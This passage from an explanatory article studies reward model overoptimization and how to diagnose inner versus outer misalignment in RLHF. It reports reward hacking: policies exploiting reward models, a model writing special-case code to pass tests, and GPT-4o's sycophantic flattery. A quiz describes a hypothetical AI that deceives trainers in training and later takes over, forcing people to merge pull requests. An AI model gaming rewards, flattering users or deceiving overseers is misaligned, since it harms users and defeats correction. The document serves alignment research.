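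1. A policy wrote pairs of answers, and the gold model marked the one it scored higher as preferred. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers held back a tenth for testing.
2. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from these comparisons.
3. The researchers froze one of the smaller models, optimized a policy against it, and recorded how the gold score changed.

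The gold model's score is the true reward in this experiment, so the labels are correct by construction, with no evaluator errors or disagreements. If the learned reward model's score keeps rising while the gold score falls, the policy has succeeded at its training task, and the growing gap is due to error in the learned reward model.

Part of that gap may come from limited capacity rather than misgeneralization in the narrow sense, since a network with 3 million parameters may be unable to represent the gold model's rule however many comparisons it is trained on. But the gap also shrank when the researchers added comparisons without changing the reward model's size, so limited data accounts for part of it.

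### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues optimized in two ways. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence of the selected answers from the reference policy follows from $n$ alone:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{bon}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

A thousand draws give a KL divergence of 5.9, and 60,000 give 10. The other method was reinforcement learning with Proximal Policy Optimization, and most runs used no explicit KL penalty.

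Write $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The square root is natural because KL divergence grows with the square of a small change in the policy. Setting the reference policy's average gold score to zero, Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d).$$

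Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted numbers, and this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it.

The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gold score peaks at 1, at a divergence of 4, which takes about 150 draws. It falls back to its starting level at a divergence of 16, which takes about 24 million draws. Halving $\beta$ would double the height of the peak and quadruple the divergence at which it occurs.

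The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and declines more gradually than the best-of-n curve, reaching zero at 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula can't hold very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-n formula passed a stricter test, since the researchers chose it from results up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then used it to predict results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

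The learned score was harder to model but eventually grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If its slope is $s$, the gap between learned and gold scores under best-of-n sampling is about

$$(s - \alpha)\, d + \beta d^2.$$

Gao and colleagues interpret the first term as the effect of selecting for random noise, which would never lower the gold score by itself, as in the earlier bell-curve example. They attribute the second term, and therefore the decline, mainly to answers unlike those in the training comparisons. This is their interpretation of the fit, since they did not measure the two kinds of error separately.

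### Size, data and the method of optimization

With the policy fixed at 1.2 billion parameters and the data at 90,000 comparisons, larger reward models gave higher gold scores. For best-of-n sampling, both coefficients changed smoothly with reward model size. For reinforcement learning, a single $\alpha$ fitted every size, while $\beta$ fell as the reward model grew. A larger reward model thus helped mainly by delaying and reducing the decline in gold score.

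More comparisons also raised the gold score, but the pattern was less clean. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Repeating data helped less than adding new data. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the validation loss at 0.684, barely below the 0.693 of random guessing, while a single pass over 8,000 reached 0.655.

Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold score than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between learned and gold scores. The comparison covered only two sizes, both small by current standards. NVIDIA, however, observed in 2026 that larger and more capable policies exploit reward models more. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for policies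 able to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling, both to reach the same gold score and to overoptimize, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimization under both methods. The two methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the learned score, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher peak gold score.

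An explicit KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. Like early stopping, it only limited how far the policy drifted. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings.

### A gold model is not a person

One example from the paper shows both the method and its main weakness. A reward model with 12 million parameters chose among the policy's answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?"

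| Answers drawn | Answer chosen | Learned score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rambling text about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The small reward model scored the tornado above the sponge, and the gold score fell. Results for single questions are noisy, however, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole above the sponge, the riddle's usual solution, so the pothole is the better answer by the experiment's definition, though most people would disagree.

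Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it defines the labels as correct. This excludes overoptimization that arises because human labels can differ from what people really want. For example, a robot hand trained on human feedback learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Scoring policies with the gold model also misses errors that it shares with the smaller models. They all use the GPT-3 architecture, and if they all overrate long answers, longer answers will count as progress and the measured gap will understate the real one. This is a realistic worry because Christian and colleagues found that reward models agree with each other more than with human volunteers. The measured gap could also overstate the real one, because a heavily optimized policy may write text that the gold model never learned to judge and could wrongly score low. The summarization experiment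 is somewhat reassuring because human judgments showed a similar rise and fall, though it covered far fewer policies and reward models.

### More comparisons and a larger gold model

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give a formula for the effect of the amount of data, which the 2022 experiments lacked. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their learned reward models have 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. For each reward model, they ran best-of-$n$ sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt (a KL divergence of about 8), and recorded the highest average gold score at any $n$.

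This peak rose in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. For the smallest reward models, that formula explained 99.2% of the variance across ten dataset sizes, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and the square root fit significantly better only for the larger reward models. Under either formula, each additional comparison raises the peak by less than the one before.

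Their theoretical argument explains why returns might diminish so fast. Suppose the gold rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of those answers suits any given prompt. A policy with a KL budget of $K$ can then improve on the reference policy by at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}.$$

A set of $M$ comparisons includes at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ suit the prompt. The policy has information about only these answers, so it can do no better than choose the best of them. The best of $N$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ standard deviations above the average, which puts the ceiling at about $\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$. Once the KL budget $K$ exceeds $\log(2pM)$, increasing it cannot raise this ceiling. If $2pM$ is 1,000, raising the ceiling by 41% takes a thousand times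 as many comparisons.

In this model, comparing two answers gives no information about a third. A real reward model extrapolates to the third answer, which helps when it extrapolates correctly and can make the policy worse when it doesn't. The theory therefore explains a plateau better than it explains a decline.

Aouad and colleagues enlarged the dataset by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of labels. The trend held when random labelling noise reversed about a third of the comparisons. They selected answers from a fixed pool or reweighted the pool to approximate the optimal policy under a KL penalty, but never trained a policy. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

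Other follow-ups have used a language model as the judge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula also fits methods with no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgements in place of gold scores. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) studies retraining the reward model between rounds. It mostly uses a gold model but repeats its test with GPT-4.1 nano as both labeler and final judge. These tests still don't use human judges, but they make the result less dependent on one gold model.

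### Evidence from recent training runs

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek used only rule-based rewards to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, released in January 2025. It said that during large-scale reinforcement learning, the policy may exploit errors in a neural reward model, which is commonly called reward hacking. Retraining the reward model to keep up with the policy would also have taken more computation and complicated the process.

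DeepSeek did use learned rewards for general helpfulness when training the related model R1, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. It reported that longer training on such a reward could lead to reward hacking, and published a run in which the learned reward rose while performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined. A helpfulness reward isn't meant to measure programming skill, so the run shows that another ability got worse but doesn't directly show that helpfulness fell.

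Rule-based rewards also have gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a checker that looks only at the final answer gives the same reward to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Training against a frozen reward model can still improve a policy substantially. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 51,200 of its own responses, scored by Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B. That reward model led RewardBench 2 in mid-2025. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model compares answers, rose from 15.8% to 26.0%, but its answers also became 43% longer. After correction for length, the win rate rose from 15.5% to 21.9%, over a third less than the uncorrected gain. The policy's score on another test, MT-Bench, stayed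 at 6.4.

Huang, Xia and colleagues also describe a failed run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy persistently exploited this, and training collapsed. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) presents similar cases, including overcautious answers that open with "I'm sorry, I cannot" and overlong answers about Christmas and cacti.

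The apology rule could plausibly have come from safety data, in which the better answer to a dangerous request is often an apologetic refusal. Apologies would then accompany good answers in correctly labelled comparisons, as length did in the three-answer example. But the case study gives no scores or information about the labels, so the evaluators themselves may instead have favoured apologetic answers.

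## Telling reward model errors from evaluator errors and policy misgeneralization

A policy may fill its answers with apologies because its evaluators favored them, because its reward model learned the wrong rule from good judgements, or because the policy itself generalized badly from correct rewards. Each cause needs a different fix. Better instructions for evaluators won't correct the second problem, and a better reward model won't correct the third.

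Researchers have sorted such failures by comparing objectives, checking the feedback used in training, and looking for the root cause. We can test each method on the length example. Its evaluators were always right, but its reward model learned to score by length, and its policy, trained with $\beta = 1$, usually gives answer C, which is long and wrong.

### Comparing objectives

The objective-based method distinguishes the objective the designers intended, the one they designed the system to optimize, and the one its behaviour reveals it to be pursuing. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's CSET, lists nearly the same three levels for machine learning in general: the task the designer wants performed, the proxy objective the designer specifies, and what the system does. A gap between the intended and designed objectives is outer misalignment, and a gap between the designed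 and revealed objectives is inner misalignment.

In the length example, the designers intended correctness, but the policy's behaviour favours length. Whether this failure is outer or inner depends on what counts as the designed objective. It is outer if the objective is the reward model's score, because that score already favours length and the policy matches it, and inner if the objective is the evaluators' judgement, because the evaluators favour correctness and the policy departs from their judgement. The two-level table avoids this choice by giving each network its own objective, while the single-system view takes the evaluators' judgement as the designed objective.

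Some recent papers treat the reward model's score as the policy's objective. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) compares the learned reward directly with human preferences and classifies any difference as misspecification, even when it comes from the reward model's own limits as a learned system. *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026) treats the combined output of a verifier, a reward model and a monitor of the policy's written reasoning as one reward function. If the reward model generalizes incorrectly, the policy is still maximizing reward as its developers trained it to, but "the reward we give it is not the reward we want". This describes the policy's situation fairly but leaves out why the reward is wrong, which a developer needs to know before repairing it.

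### Checking the feedback

The generalization-based method starts from the feedback used in training. The failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the system still behaves badly in new situations.

In the length example, the policy received bad feedback, because answer C got 10 points when a wrong answer deserved 2 on the same scale. The feedback to the reward model was good, because every label was right. The method therefore gives the same two results as the two-level table, without anyone having to decide which objective is the real one. It also helps developers choose a repair, since they can fix bad feedback at its source and treat bad generalization by varying the training data.

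The difficulty is defining "bad feedback". By the simplest definition, good feedback rewards good outputs and doesn't reward bad ones. A stricter definition also requires that the system produced the good output for good reasons.

*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* (2025) describes an experiment in which these definitions lead to opposite conclusions. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems with test cases, one of which was incorrect. The model could pass every test only by writing a special exception into its program, which the researchers counted as a hack. With a prompt that encouraged hacking, the model hacked 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten attempts at each problem and kept only honest solutions. They then trained the model on these solutions, with the encouragement to hack removed from the prompt.

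The trained model hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than it had before training, and nearly as often as a model trained normally on hacks alone. A comparison model, trained on honest solutions without the change of prompt, hacked less than before training. The reasoning that came with the honest solutions probably caused the increase. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them.

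The failure is inner on the simple definition, which counts this training feedback as perfect, but outer on the strict definition, because much of the feedback reinforced bad reasons. The researchers confirmed the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice variant of it, and they think it is almost certainly not why leading models hack their rewards today. But it shows that correct scores for final answers can't guarantee a good policy, even on problems just like those in training.

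### Looking for the root cause

Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) first defines the two types of misalignment by how a trained policy's behaviour in a new environment scores under the original reward function. Competent but undesirable behaviour is an outer failure if it scores high and an inner failure if it scores low. Incompetent behaviour is instead a capability failure.

This works when the new environment resembles the old one. After a large change, there may be many reasonable ways to extend the reward function, even for human evaluators, and the verdict depends on which one is chosen. Ngo therefore looks at what caused the misbehaviour. If the policy does no further learning in the new environment, rewards there can't have caused it, so the causes must be the policy's training rewards and its inductive biases. The failure is outer if it comes mainly from incorrect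 training rewards, and inner if it comes mainly from inductive biases.

Since the training rewards and the policy's own biases both contribute to everything a policy does, Ngo suggests measuring how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent the failure. The failure is clearly outer misalignment if a few easily corrected data points had a large effect on the misbehaviour, and clearly inner misalignment if the policy is so biased towards misbehaving that it would do so under almost any rewards.

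In the length example with $\beta = 1$, lowering the score of C from 10 to 7.6 and leaving the other two scores alone is enough to make the correct answer B the most common one. Lowering it to 3.2 brings C back to about 1% of answers, its share under the reference policy. The policy's whole failure comes from one wrong score that is easy to correct, so that failure is outer. The reward model's failure can't be corrected this way, because none of its labels was wrong, and reversing some of them would only teach it a different bad rule. More varied comparisons would have helped, so by Ngo's criterion the reward model's failure comes from its inductive bias towards length and is inner.

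Ngo also applies the idea to a policy's goals, meaning internal representations of outcomes that strongly correlate with the value the policy places on those outcomes. A misaligned goal is an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented it. If developers learn to reward a network's internal activity as well as its outputs, more failures will count as outer failures. Ngo regards that as an advantage, because outer failures are easier to understand and therefore easier to fix.

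Ngo asks how easily new rewards would change the goals of a policy that keeps learning after release. If the goals would change quickly, better rewards after release could have prevented the harm, and the failure is an outer misalignment in this online sense. If they would change slowly, the cause lies in earlier training. Changing a goal might take 10 updates or 100,000, and Ngo treats the distinction as a spectrum.

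### A quiz about pull requests

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks it is a mistake to sort arbitrary failures into inner and outer ones. Shah tested colleagues' intuitions with a quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program. Human programmers merge the requests they find useful, and the AI gets a reward for each merge. Throughout training, the programmers judge every request correctly. After release, the AI builds "human farms", where it forces people to merge requests that add useless print statements all day.

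A longer version of the story adds that the AI knew it was in training and wrote useful requests to deceive the programmers, while already planning its takeover. Shah put both versions to ten or more full-time alignment researchers. Most called the short version an outer failure, and almost all called the longer one an inner failure. The longer version only adds information, so anyone who is sure that it describes an inner failure should have called the short version inner or ambiguous.

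One researcher defended the pattern of answers by arguing that the short version is ambiguous but more likely to have an outer cause. Another replied that both versions are clearly inner failures, because training never rewarded the AI for behaviour the programmers didn't want. Shah agreed that this applies the generalization-based method consistently, given the simple definition of good feedback, but objected that most real failures are mixtures. Some of the feedback will have been bad, and nobody has said how many bad rewards turn an inner failure into an outer one. Often there is also no single root cause.

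He objects to comparing objectives for a different reason, which is that it requires knowing what reward the designers "would have" given in situations that never came up. The programmers' objective might have been how useful a programmer would judge a pull request to be, or the chance that a programmer clicks "merge". These objectives gave the same rewards in training but would give different rewards on a human farm.

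With a reward model, developers can often find out what the reward would have been by running the model or asking the evaluators, as another reply to Shah pointed out. In the length example they could do both, but the two methods would disagree. The network gives C 10 points, while evaluators would prefer the correct answer, B, to C.

Shah allows that the distinction between inner and outer failures is clear in some cases. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, an agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. That failure is outer because the points were a badly chosen reward. In CoinRun, the reward was right, so the failure is inner. Programmers wrote both rewards as code, so there is no dispute about their value in a new situation. For less clear cases, Shah would use the distinction only to organize a plan: decide what good feedback is, build a process that provides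 it, then search for new situations in which the system would act badly and fix those. Even there, he would drop the words "inner" and "outer" and talk about feedback quality and the distribution of training data.

That advice suits reward models, since both phrases refer to something a developer can change. But a developer with a misbehaving policy still has to find out whether the feedback or the data was at fault, and for which of the two networks.

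### A score the policy never received

The methods' results differ most clearly when the reward model is wrong about something the policy never did in training. Suppose the policy in the length example trains only on questions to which it gives answers like A and B. It receives 2 points for wrong answers and 4 for correct ones, the same gap as under the true reward. After release, people ask it a new kind of question, and it gives wrong 500-word answers. A developer runs the reward model on one of these answers and gets a score of 10.

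If the designed objective is the network's score, the policy's behaviour fits it perfectly, so the failure is outer under the objective-based definition. It is also outer under Ngo's behavioural definition, since the original reward function scores the bad behaviour highly. But that score had no effect on the policy. Changing it from 10 to minus 100 and repeating the training with the same random choices would produce a policy with identical weights.

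The developer could replace the reward model with the true reward plus 2, the constant difference between them on familiar answers. Every reward in training would stay the same, and so would the policy. But the failure would now count as inner under the objective-based method, because C scores badly under the true reward. Two identical policies with identical histories would get different labels because of rewards that were never used in training. One reply to Shah made this objection in general terms, calling it nonsensical to classify a failure by a reward that had no influence on the final model. Shah agreed that this was another good reason to be sceptical of the method.

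The causal methods classify both runs as policy misgeneralization, because the rewards the policy received were correct and the policy generalized badly from them. The reward model is also wrong about C, but this is a separate error that hasn't yet done any damage. It will matter if developers train the next policy on the new questions.

In *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020), John Wentworth reaches the opposite conclusion by counting the training environment as part of the objective. He takes outer alignment to mean that every system that does well in training also does well after release. The length-trained policy did as well as possible in training but failed later, so by this definition the objective and environment were jointly at fault, and the failure is outer. Inner failures can occur only if training optimizes imperfectly, for instance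 because a hidden optimizer exploits weaknesses in the training algorithm.

A commenter objected that no training environment can include everything that happens after release, so in practice every problem would count as outer. Wentworth replied that training doesn't have to match the world as long as the resulting system is robust to the changes that matter. After further discussion, he concluded that Hubinger and Ngo, who disagreed with him, were counting generalization errors as inner by definition.

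The same discussion produced two definitions of outer alignment. Under Hubinger's, a reward function is outer aligned if it encourages good behaviour in the limit of infinite data. Under another participant's, it only has to do so on the training distribution. Infinite data would include answers like C, which the length rule would reward, so the reward fails Hubinger's test but passes the other, because the training distribution contains only A and B.

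Mixing definitions of outer and inner alignment can leave a failure that counts as neither. For example, a reward function might give 100 points for walking into lava, but the training environment might contain no lava. If outer alignment concerns only the training environment, the reward function is outer aligned. If inner alignment means behaving well according to the reward function, a robot that later walks into lava is inner aligned too. The same would happen with answer C, where the learned reward was fine in training and the policy does what earns a high learned reward, so nothing appears to have gone wrong. Anyone who judges the reward only on the training distribution therefore has to judge the policy by what the designers wanted, not by the reward.

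It can be hard to establish whether a policy ever received a score for a particular answer. In a run of 980,000 responses, like the one NVIDIA reported for its Super model, an answer with a probability of one in a million has a 62% chance of appearing at least once. For an answer with a probability of one in ten million, the chance is 9%. A single appearance may change the policy little, but a high score makes the answer more likely to appear again.

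### Google DeepMind's two sources of misalignment

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out Google DeepMind's approach to severe risks from advanced AI. They use neither "inner" nor "outer" for their main division and name two sources of misalignment:

- *Specification gaming* occurs when the specification used to design a system is flawed, for example because the reward function or training data give it incentives that its designers don't want.
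- *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when a system learns an unintended goal that is consistent with its training data but produces undesired outputs in new situations.

These definitions classify the original length example much as the two-level table does. The policy's failure is specification gaming, because its reward function was flawed. The reward model's failure fits the pattern of goal misgeneralization, if a scoring network can be said to have a goal, because it learned an unintended rule that was consistent with its comparisons.

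The case of the unseen answer is less obvious, because "the specification" could include every score the reward model would give. But specification gaming is defined in terms of incentives, and a score the policy never receives gives it no incentive. Goal misgeneralization requires only that the learned goal fit the training data, which "write longer answers" does. On the natural reading, then, the 2025 paper's definitions classify this case as goal misgeneralization, as the causal methods do.

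DeepMind's account of goal misgeneralization shifted slightly between 2022 and 2025. DeepMind (2022) stressed that the failure can occur even when the specification is correct. Shah and colleagues (2025) write that it can occur when the specification is *underspecified*, meaning that several goals fit it on the training data but differ on new data. The later wording fits the length example better, because the correct comparisons in that example were equally compatible with length as the goal.

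They also divide the reasons for misaligned behaviour into incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition from other causes, but warn that these may not be clearly separable. For example, they list a possible reason of each kind for *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Raters may have given better feedback to responses that matched their views, and some part of the model may infer the user's opinion, which then influences the answer. Both can be true of one model, since the feedback could have produced that mechanism.

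Another of their examples resembles Shah's quiz, except that the reviewers sometimes miss subtle faults. The AI system again writes code and earns rewards when people deploy its pull requests, so some of its training rewards are wrong. The failure therefore has an outer cause, regardless of how the system later pursues its goal of getting requests deployed.

### Three questions

For a system with a learned reward, most of the useful information comes from three questions about a particular bad output:

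1. Would the evaluators have judged it correctly, under the conditions in which they made their comparisons?
2. Did the reward model disagree with the judgement they would have given?
3. Did the policy receive that score in training, often enough to affect what it learned?

The questions follow the three steps of RLHF. The main combinations of answers lead to these diagnoses:

| Evaluators' judgement | Reward model | Policy received the score | Diagnosis |
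|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agrees with them | Yes | Evaluator error |
| Right | Disagrees with them | Yes | Reward model misgeneralization |
| Right | Disagrees with them | No | Policy misgeneralization, plus an error in the reward model that did not cause it |
| Right | Agrees with them | No | Policy misgeneralization |
| Right | Agrees with them | Yes | The policy failed to learn from a correct reward |

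Answer C in the original length example belongs in the second row. If C never comes up in the policy's training, the case belongs in the third row.

Each question needs different evidence. Developers can show the output to evaluators again with the original instructions, and then to experts who have more time and information. They can also score the output with the reward model and compare that score with the one it gives another answer to the same prompt. They need records of the training run to find out what reward the policy received. Outsiders rarely have any of this evidence, so many published cases remain undecided.

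### A robot hand that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) contains the standard example of evaluator error. A robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned instead to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only seemed to the evaluators to be grasping the object.

The evaluators would have misjudged this output because they saw a flat image and couldn't tell how far the hand was from the object. OpenAI does not report the reward model's scores, but a reward model that reproduced the evaluators' choices would have rated the false grasp highly. The policy also received those rewards in training, because the system kept collecting comparisons as the policy's behaviour changed. This case therefore belongs in the first row of the table.

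OpenAI solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the image so that people could estimate depth, which supports the diagnosis of evaluator error. More comparisons from the same camera without the lines would only have reinforced the mistake. In the length example, by contrast, more varied comparisons by the same evaluators would have fixed the problem.

This counts as an evaluator error because the judgements that reached the reward model were wrong, even though the evaluators chose sensibly given what they could see. Casper and colleagues class it as a problem of partial observability. Anyone standing next to the robot would have judged the grasp correctly, so the question about evaluators has to specify their working conditions.

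### The GPT-4o rollback

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. Its initial explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

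OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail on May 2. The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, each with its own weight. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

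The evidence leans towards evaluator error, with the users as evaluators. Before the release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' reaction. If users approved of flattering answers that were bad for them, a reward model could have learned their ratings perfectly and still encouraged sycophancy. OpenAI later planned to change how it collects feedback and to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which also fits this explanation.

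But OpenAI's two posts don't settle the matter, because they do not state whether a learned reward model turned the ratings into scores. If one did, it may have learned a cruder rule than the users followed, such as "agreement earns a thumbs-up", and overrated extreme flattery that many users would have marked down. General approval in a trial can't rule this out, because people may like a model overall and dislike its most fawning answers. To find out, one would need to compare users' ratings of the most sycophantic answers with the scores those answers received in training.

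The three questions do not cover the possibility that OpenAI, which chose the weights of its reward signals, gave the ratings too much influence. That would have produced a bad total reward even if the ratings were informative and any reward model reproduced them well. It would be an ordinary specification error by the designers, with no fault in the evaluators' judgements or in any network's generalization.

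### When both levels fail

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins are a clearer example of a flawed reward combined with a policy that generalized beyond it. OpenAI applied the "Nerdy" reward, which favoured goblins, only when the prompt asked for that personality. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so the average Nerdy response had about 78 times as many as the average response without the personality.

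The policy received the inflated score in training under the Nerdy prompt, so its habit of mentioning goblins under that prompt is an outer failure, whether the reward was learned or hand-written. OpenAI tracked goblin mentions both with and without the prompt and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. Since the policy never received that reward without the prompt, the habit there is the policy's own generalization.

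The distinction is again harder to draw in later models. OpenAI reused some of its models' outputs as examples for further training, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor. An earlier model's bad generalization had become a flaw in a later model's training data. OpenAI addressed both problems by removing the reward signal and filtering creature words out of the training data.

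*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) found a similar spread from one behaviour to a quite different one. Training a model to game coding tasks raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing in that training rewarded sycophancy. Training on sycophancy raised how often it gamed coding tasks from 4.2% to 28.3%.

If a developer asks the three questions about one of the new sycophantic answers, the diagnosis is policy misgeneralization, because the policy never received a reward for such an answer. Ngo's question about prevention leads to a different diagnosis. Correct rewards for the coding tasks would presumably have prevented the extra sycophancy, so its root cause is a flawed reward in another domain. To find such a cause, the developer has to trace the behaviour back to the training outputs the policy learned it from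 and ask the three questions about those.

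## Training with no separate reward model, or with a chain of models

The three diagnostic questions assume a single reward model between the evaluators and the policy. Some training methods use no separate reward model, and others use a chain of two or more models.

### A policy that is its own reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, a method that fits the policy to the comparisons directly, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty, rearranged to give the reward: $\beta \log(\pi_{\text{opt}}/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. DPO replaces $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ with the policy in training, $\pi$, and puts the result into the Bradley-Terry model. As Raheja and Pochhi (2026) explain in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, the term with $Z(x)$ then cancels, because both answers in a comparison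 belong to the same prompt. The loss on a comparison between a winner $w$ and a loser $l$ becomes

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(l \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the reward model's log loss with $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the score. Researchers call that quantity the policy's *implicit reward*. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference policy does has an implicit reward of 0.23.

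In the three-answer example, suppose developers run DPO with $\beta = 1$ on comparisons between A and B until the implicit reward of B, the correct answer, is 2 points above A's. The policy then gives B 4.8 times as often as A. The loss contains no term for C, the long wrong answer, so it is 0.127 both for a policy that gives B 82.5% of the time and C 0.3%, and for one that gives B 8.7% of the time and C 89.5%. How the network generalizes from A and B determines which policy training produces.

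The second policy overrates C and gives it too often. These are the same error, because the implicit reward is the logarithm of how much more often the policy gives an answer than the reference policy does. The comparisons were correct, so the failure is inner in the loose sense. The outer half of the two-level account does not apply, because no other network supplied a flawed objective. Developers also lose a chance to intervene, because they have no finished reward model to test before policy training begins.

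The two levels can remain separate even when one network fills both roles. In one experiment, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) used the same version of a language model as the starting policy and as the source of its rewards. The scoring copy stayed fixed while the policy changed, so the policy could still have drifted towards answers that the scoring copy overrated. If developers use a DPO-trained model's implicit reward to train a second policy, that policy has an ordinary learned reward, and the two levels are separate again.

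### Overoptimization without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* left open what overoptimization would look like under its new method, DPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* studied this in 2024. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven values of $\beta$ and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

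Win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy, much as they do with an explicit reward model. Under weak penalties, most of the largest models did best after a quarter of a pass through the data and then got worse. The smallest model got worse almost immediately. IPO was less prone to this decline than the other two methods.

DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, so the usual explanation of overoptimization, that training discovers answers the reward model overrates, doesn't quite fit. The 2024 paper attributes the decline to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. In its simplest example, there are three possible answers, and two evaluators disagree about which of the first two is better. A policy that splits its answers evenly between those two minimizes the loss, but so does one that nearly always gives the third answer, which nobody compared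 with anything.

The researchers also ran all three methods on a small simulated task with a single comparison. The policies moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data, while both compared sequences became less likely. These results suggest that without a reward model, the policy has the generalization problem instead, because it has to generalize from the same few comparisons. Raheja and Pochhi, by contrast, write that DPO deals with the problem of reward model generalization by eliminating the reward model.

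Length again played a part, accounting for more of the implicit reward in smaller models and under tighter penalties. The researchers suspect that a policy with limited capacity relies more on simple features. Correcting for length did not stop the decline, so length can't have been the only cause. With DPO and SLiC, the accuracy of the implicit reward on comparisons had little or no correlation with the policy's win rate. These were small models judged by GPT-4, and the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in current models.

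### How implicit rewards generalize

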